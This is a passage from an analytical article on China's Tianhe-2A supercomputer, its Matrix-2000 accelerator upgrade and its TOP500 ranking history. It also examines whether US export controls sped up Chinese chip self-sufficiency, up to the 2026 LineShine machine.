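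The missing score doesn't show that the upgraded machine did badly, since NUDT may not have run the benchmark or may not have published the result. But a rough calculation suggests that the upgrade would have brought little or no improvement. The measured memory bandwidth of a Matrix-2000 was 96 GB/s, according to insideHPC, or about 3.4 million GB/s for all of them. Programs usually store each nonzero entry of a sparse matrix in 12 bytes, 8 for the number and 4 for its position, and do two operations with it. At that rate the accelerators could do at most about 570 teraflops, even ignoring the memory traffic for the vectors. The Xeons could have added something, and a more compact way of storing the matrix would raise the limit. Still, the accelerators would have had to run close to their full measured bandwidth just to match the old machine. The speedup of such programs therefore can't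 be inferred from the near-doubling on Linpack.

### From first place to off the list

The record for the Guangzhou centre at TOP500 gives the machine's rank on every list:

| Lists | Rank |
|---|---|
| June 2013 to November 2015 | 1 |
| June 2016 to November 2017 | 2 |
| June 2018 to November 2019 | 4 |
| June 2020 | 5 |
| November 2020 | 6 |
| June and November 2021 | 7 |
| June 2022 | 9 |
| November 2022 and June 2023 | 10 |
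| November 2023 | 14 |
| June 2024 | 16 |
| November 2024 | 24 |
| June 2025 | 31 |

The upgrade did not improve the machine's rank at first. It fell from second to fourth in June 2018 because Summit and Sierra had entered above it. It would have been fourth with its old score too, since the fifth-place machine had only 19.9 petaflops. Even if the upgrade had been finished on time, the machine's 61.44 petaflops would still have placed it second in 2016, behind TaihuLight with 93. The higher score later kept the machine in the top ten until 2023.

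Tianhe-2A's Linpack score stayed at 61.44 petaflops from 2018 onwards, but its rank on the TOP500 list fell as faster machines joined. By June 2025, 30 machines were ahead of it, compared with three in 2018.

Tianhe-2A is missing from the November 2025 list, where its score would fall between those of the machines in 35th and 36th place, which have 63.46 and 56.60 petaflops (TOP500, 2025). It is also missing from the June 2026 list, where it would fall between 45th and 46th place (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). It was still fast enough to qualify, since the machine in 484th place in November 2025 had just 2.62 petaflops. Somebody must have removed the entry, perhaps because the centre had shut the machine down, but TOP500 gives no reason. TaihuLight remained on the list, so old Chinese machines were not removed as a group. A return in November 2026 is very unlikely, because TOP500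 (2026) reports only 27 new systems on that list, and no big Chinese one apart from LineShine, a Shenzhen machine that has held first place since June.

### A list without China's fastest machines

TOP500 ranks only machines whose owners run Linpack and submit the result. In 2018 this may have made China look stronger than it was. TOP500's *Highlights* (2018) counts 206 Chinese systems and 124 American ones on the June list, although the American systems had a larger share of the total speed (38.2% against 29.1%). The Next Platform complained that manufacturers were running Linpack on commercial clusters that did little or no scientific computing, and named the Chinese companies Lenovo, Sugon and Inspur among those filling the middle of the list.

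The bias then reversed because Chinese centres stopped submitting their fastest machines. Sources disagree about when this happened. Jon Peddie Research (2026) dates China's last Linpack submission to 2019. Tom's Hardware puts the halt at around 2021, after the United States had added more Chinese supercomputing organisations to the Entity List. Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) says China returned in June 2026 "after 3 years". The dates may refer to different things, since companies could have kept submitting ordinary clusters after the national centres stopped. Two unlisted machines, Sunway's OceanLight and NUDT's own Tianhe-3, still appeared in papers for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing, and specialists have long believed that China was operating machines capable of at least 1,000 petaflops.

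On the June 2025 TOP500 list, China had 46 systems and the United States 173. China had added none for two lists in a row. Old machines drop off as the entry threshold rises, so a country that submits nothing new will decline on the list however much it builds. The omission of newer Chinese machines also made Tianhe-2A's rank too high. It was listed 31st in June 2025, but it would have been 33rd at best if OceanLight and Tianhe-3 are as fast as specialists believe.

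LineShine entered the TOP500 list in June 2026 in first place, with 2,198 petaflops. The next Chinese machine was TaihuLight in 27th place, which was ten years old and less than a twentieth as fast.

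## How far China had replaced American chips

In the upgrade, NUDT replaced the American chips that did most of Tianhe-2's arithmetic but kept the American processors that ran its programs. Later Chinese supercomputers used neither type of American chip. People still disagree about whether the US restriction sped up that change or only made it more expensive.

### The Chinese and foreign parts of Tianhe-2A

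NUDT designed the Matrix-2000, which supplied about 92% of the machine's peak speed. If the rumour that the chip used ARM cores is true, its instruction set came from a British company, but NUDT still designed the arrangement of cores, caches and links.

Less is known about how and where the chip was made. NUDT's people "claim it was fabbed in China", Dongarra told HPCwire, but they did not want to disclose the process. A process is a generation of manufacturing technology, usually named by a length in nanometres, and knowing it would narrow down which factories could have made the chip.

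The claim that a Chinese factory made the Matrix-2000 is plausible. By 2016 a Chinese factory had made the SW26010, the processor in Sunway TaihuLight, on a 28-nanometre process, according to *U.S. Leadership in High Performance Computing (HPC)* (2016), the report of a meeting of about 60 experts prompted by leaders in the US National Security Agency and Department of Energy. The SW26010 has a peak of about 3.06 teraflops, somewhat more than the Matrix-2000, so Chinese factories could make a chip of this class, though that doesn't prove that one of them made the Matrix-2000.

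Even chips made in Chinese factories depended on foreign machinery. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, puts Chinese firms' share of the chip-making equipment bought in China at 9.6% in 2023 and cites another estimate of 15%. The share was presumably lower in 2017.

No node could run without its host processors, which were Intel Xeons from 2013. NUDT already had enough Xeons, so the upgrade did not show whether NUDT could replace them. Feldman wrote in 2017 that the Xeons would stay "at least for the time being".

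NUDT wrote the accelerator's software using existing open-source code. The chip ran a small operating system based on Linux, and the OpenCL compiler used LLVM, a collection of compiler components that began at the University of Illinois. Relying on this code was safer than buying processors, because anyone can copy it and US export rules generally do not cover open-source code once it is public.

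Tianhe-2A needed 35,584 Matrix-2000s, plus spares, and no other machine on the June 2018 TOP500 list used the chip. NUDT had shown that it could supply enough chips for one very large computer, which is far fewer than a market would need.

### Did the restriction backfire?

When Lu announced the "China Accelerator" in July 2015, The Next Platform recalled the expectation that blocking Intel would only hasten Chinese designs and concluded that this "is exactly what has happened". In March 2017, Addison Snell, who runs the supercomputing market research firm Intersect360 Research, told a US congressional commission that the controls were "counterproductive" because their immediate result was to boost China's own technology (Snell 2017, *China's Pursuit of Next Frontier Tech*). Snell also accepted that the controls had "certainly delayed" the planned upgrades.

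Snell's main example was TaihuLight, since NUDT had not yet presented the finished Matrix-2000. TaihuLight, which used only Chinese processors, took first place in June 2016. That was 22 months after the Commerce Department's letter to Intel and 16 months after the Entity List rule. TaihuLight is weak evidence that the restriction backfired, because too little time had passed for the restriction to have prompted the project. Its builders would have had to design the 260-core SW26010 processor, manufacture more than 40,000 of them, assemble the machine and adapt large scientific programs to it. Dongarra estimated that NUDT needed about two years to design and build the Matrix-2000 alone. Work on the SW26010 almost certainly began before the letter.

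The restriction could still have increased TaihuLight's funding or made the project more urgent. The NSA-DOE report says the machine entered service six months ahead of schedule but gives no reason.

The Matrix-2000 is a better example. NUDT had intended to install Intel's next accelerator, and Feldman calls the Chinese chip "plan B". NUDT was probably developing an accelerator before the refusal, but without the refusal it would have had little reason to use the Matrix-2000 in its most important machine, because the chip had less memory bandwidth than Intel's and required users to learn new software.

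The same thing happened later with Chinese buyers in general, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. For decades the government had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results, because foreign chips were generally better. Export controls gave companies a new reason to switch, because they now risked losing access to foreign chips altogether. Restrictions can therefore increase demand for domestic chips even if they don't help engineers design them.

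### What the restriction cost

The upgraded machine entered the TOP500 list in fourth place, two and a half years after NUDT had planned to finish it. The restriction probably did not cause all of that delay. In the November 2016 list that Snell describes, Cori, a large American machine with Knights Landing chips, was in fifth place. If NUDT had received Knights Landing chips at about the same time as Cori did, an Intel-based upgrade might have entered the list then, about a year and a half before the Matrix-2000 did.

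During the delay, Guangzhou had to keep using the old machine, but China had a faster one, TaihuLight, at the Wuxi centre. That centre was not on the Entity List until 2021. Snell assumed that the Chinese national centres served both defence and civilian research. If so, the 2015 rule would have done little to keep fast computers from Chinese weapons designers, although moving a program from Tianhe-2 to TaihuLight would have meant adapting it to a very different processor.

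Intel lost the order, and The Next Platform warned that US chip makers could lose business in China, which was investing heavily in large systems. China also responded with its own controls. From August 2015, companies that made supercomputer components there needed export licences, according to Sovereign Data (2015), a policy brief.

The NSA-DOE report differed from Snell's view, concluding that export controls on supercomputer components hurt the competitiveness of American products and "do little to retard the development of foreign competition". If so, the controls were ineffective, but that would not mean they had accelerated Chinese work. The report offered little evidence for the claim beyond TaihuLight and the experience of the participants, ten of whom came from industry. It also recommended more government spending on supercomputing, which gave the participants a reason to stress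 Chinese strength.

### What China would have done anyway

China wanted its own chips long before 2015. A 2006 national science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, according to CSIS's paper on equipment, and a September 2015 roadmap set targets for replacing imports. According to NSA-DOE, the five-year plan in force in 2016 made domestic supercomputing a strategic goal. By then China had three competing design teams.

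The CSIS paper makes one of the more careful arguments against the idea that export controls backfire. It notes that China advanced fastest in industries such as solar cells and electric cars, where the United States imposed no export controls. Progress after a control is therefore poor evidence that the control caused it. The paper accepts that controls increased China's desire to replace foreign technology. The memory-chip maker YMTC, for instance, had more than 800 people working full-time on removing American technology in 2019, before any significant US controls applied to the company. But the paper distinguishes this desire from the ability to replace the technology, which depends on expertise, equipment and how difficult the product is to make.

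The paper covers chip-making equipment and starts with the 2018 controls, so its data do not include NUDT, but the distinction is still useful here. NUDT was able to design an accelerator, and the 2015 rule did not stop Chinese factories from buying foreign equipment to make one. Desire alone had not been enough to make NUDT replace Intel's accelerators, which it had used in 2013 and meant to use again.

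Other Chinese teams kept using American technology where they could still get it. As late as 2017, one of the country's three planned "pre-exascale" machines was to use server processor technology licensed from the American company AMD, according to The Next Platform. So without the US export restrictions, China would probably still have built a supercomputer with its own processors by 2016, but Tianhe-2A would probably have been an all-Intel machine for several more years.

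### Stricter controls and a new Tianhe chip

In April 2021 the United States extended the controls to much of the rest of Chinese supercomputing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) named seven more organisations:

- the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou;
- the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center, which developed TaihuLight's processor;
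- Sunway Microelectronics;
- Tianjin Phytium Information Technology, a processor designer.

The Bureau said they had obtained American items for work supporting China's military, its military modernisation or its weapons of mass destruction programmes. As in 2015, it published no details. But it now applied a presumption of denial to licence applications, whereas the 2015 rule had provided for case-by-case review for NUDT and its centres. The new rule also covered chip designers directly, so they needed a licence for any American item subject to the regulations, not only for finished processors.

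By then NUDT was working on a chip that did not need a Xeon. *MT-3000* (Lu, Wang and Guo, 2022) describes a processor that combines general-purpose and accelerator cores in one package. It has 16 general-purpose cores, 96 control cores and 1,536 accelerator cores, and reaches up to 11.5 teraflops, according to *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026). That is 4.7 times the peak speed of the Matrix-2000. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* gives its efficiency as 45.4 gigaflops per watt, which implies a power draw of about 250 watts, slightly more than the Matrix-2000's 240.

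An improvement of that size almost certainly required a newer manufacturing process, but outsiders can only guess which. In a passage quoted by TechPowerUp, The Next Platform assumed that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, made the MT-3000, and thought a 14, 10 or 7 nanometre process was possible. It added that SMIC could throw away most of the chips it made if NUDT did not care about the cost. A state laboratory that needs only one machine can accept that waste more easily than a business can.

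The MT-3000 is the processor of Tianhe-3, one of the fast Chinese machines missing from the TOP500 list. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* gives the machine more than 110,000 nodes and a peak of 1.6 exaflops. These figures do not quite agree, because 1.6 exaflops would take about 139,000 processors at 11.5 teraflops each. Morgan (2026), in *A Deep Dive On China's "LineShine" All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer*, gives a peak of about 2.05 exaflops and places the machine in Guangzhou. Tianjin is more likely, because only the Tianjin centre could offer computing time on the MT-3000, according to a 2023 Chinese procurement notice quoted by The Next Platform.

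The Guangzhou centre presented a newer machine, Tianhe Xingyi, in late 2023. Reports said it had a domestic processor and twice the performance of Tianhe-2, but did not specify whether that meant before or after the upgrade. The Next Platform guessed that the processor was the MT-3000. The procurement notice is slight evidence against that, although its author may have written it before the new machine was available. Whichever processor it used, the centre no longer depended on Intel for its newest system.

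### LineShine

LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that has led the TOP500 list since June 2026, reached 2.198 exaflops on Linpack, almost 36 times Tianhe-2A's score. In November it was about 21% ahead of the American machine El Capitan, according to People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026). Its chief designer, Lu Yutong, announced the Matrix-2000 in 2015 and now directs both the Shenzhen and Guangzhou centres, according to Shenzhen Government Online (2026).

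LineShine has no separate accelerators. Each node has two LX2 processors with 304 cores each, and every core has circuits for vector and matrix arithmetic. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives the peak of one LX2 as 60.3 teraflops at 690 watts, about 25 times the peak of a Matrix-2000. The LX2 also has high-bandwidth memory, which NUDT had planned for the Matrix-2000 but left out. This memory delivers about 4 TB/s, or 0.07 bytes per operation, which is hardly more per operation than the Matrix-2000 had. LineShine still leads the HPCG ranking as well, which shows that it is not just good at Linpack, although its HPCG result of 22 petaflops is only 1% of its Linpack speed.

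| | TaihuLight | Tianhe-2A | LineShine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ranked | 2016 | 2018 | 2026 |
| Runs the main program | Chinese SW26010 | Intel Xeon | Chinese-designed LX2 |
| Does most of the arithmetic | Chinese SW26010 | NUDT's Matrix-2000 | Chinese-designed LX2 |
| Manufacture of the main Chinese chip | In China, 28 nanometres | In China, NUDT said; process undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Network | Chinese, with Mellanox chips | NUDT's own | Chinese (LingQi) |
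| US licence policy for the centre | Not on the Entity List | Case by case | Presumption of denial |

Tianhe-2A still used 35,584 American processors, although TaihuLight had already shown in 2016 that a leading Chinese machine could work without them. TaihuLight did use network chips from Mellanox, an Israeli-American company, and Snell doubted that China could have built a comparable network in similar time without them. LineShine appears to go further, with both Chinese-designed processors and a Chinese network, though Morgan suspects that the network derives from InfiniBand, the technology Mellanox sold. Work on LineShine's hardware began in 2023, two years after the Shenzhen centre had come under a presumption of denial. A Chinese centre could therefore build the world's fastest listed supercomputer while it had almost no legal way to buy American processors.

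The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* calls LineShine the clearest proof yet that China's push for self-sufficiency is working, and says that US curbs accelerated it. LineShine is good evidence that the push is working. Whether the curbs accelerated it depends on what Chinese centres would have built if they could have kept buying from Intel, AMD and Nvidia, which can't be determined from LineShine alone.

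The machine also uses technology from outside China. The LX2 uses Armv9, an instruction set from the British company Arm, and the operating system is a version of Linux. People's Daily, a state newspaper, describes the high-bandwidth memory as "homegrown" but does not name a manufacturer.

As in 2017, the biggest gap in the public information is how the chip was manufactured. Dongarra writes that the LX2's manufacturer and fabrication process "are not stated". Morgan says that the Shenzhen centre designed it with Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, but ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the TOP500 list* says that the centre has not disclosed the developers and that the link to Huawei comes from an analyst firm, Jon Peddie Research. Huawei's involvement is plausible, but confirming it would only establish who designed the chip. Unless the factory and process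 are known, outsiders cannot tell how much foreign equipment the production required, what share of the chips worked or how many more China could make.

Those questions matter most for AI chips, which China needs in far larger numbers. LineShine contains about 45,000 processors, which its builders had to produce only once. It is also less impressive at the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses, coming fourth on a mixed-precision benchmark with 7.92 exaflops. The Next Web judged in June 2026 that Chinese GPUs were still several years behind those of Nvidia and AMD. Supply appears to be growing. Castro (2026) argues in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* that US controls have caused friction for China but also accelerated its push for self-sufficiency, and adds in Tech Policy Press that Huawei has expanded production capacity and improved its chips. *China's AI Chip Industry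 Takes Root*, citing Reuters, reports that the Chinese government has also ordered new state-funded data centres to use domestic chips. That order guarantees demand but doesn't show that Chinese factories can meet it, and the need for an order suggests that many buyers would still have preferred American chips.
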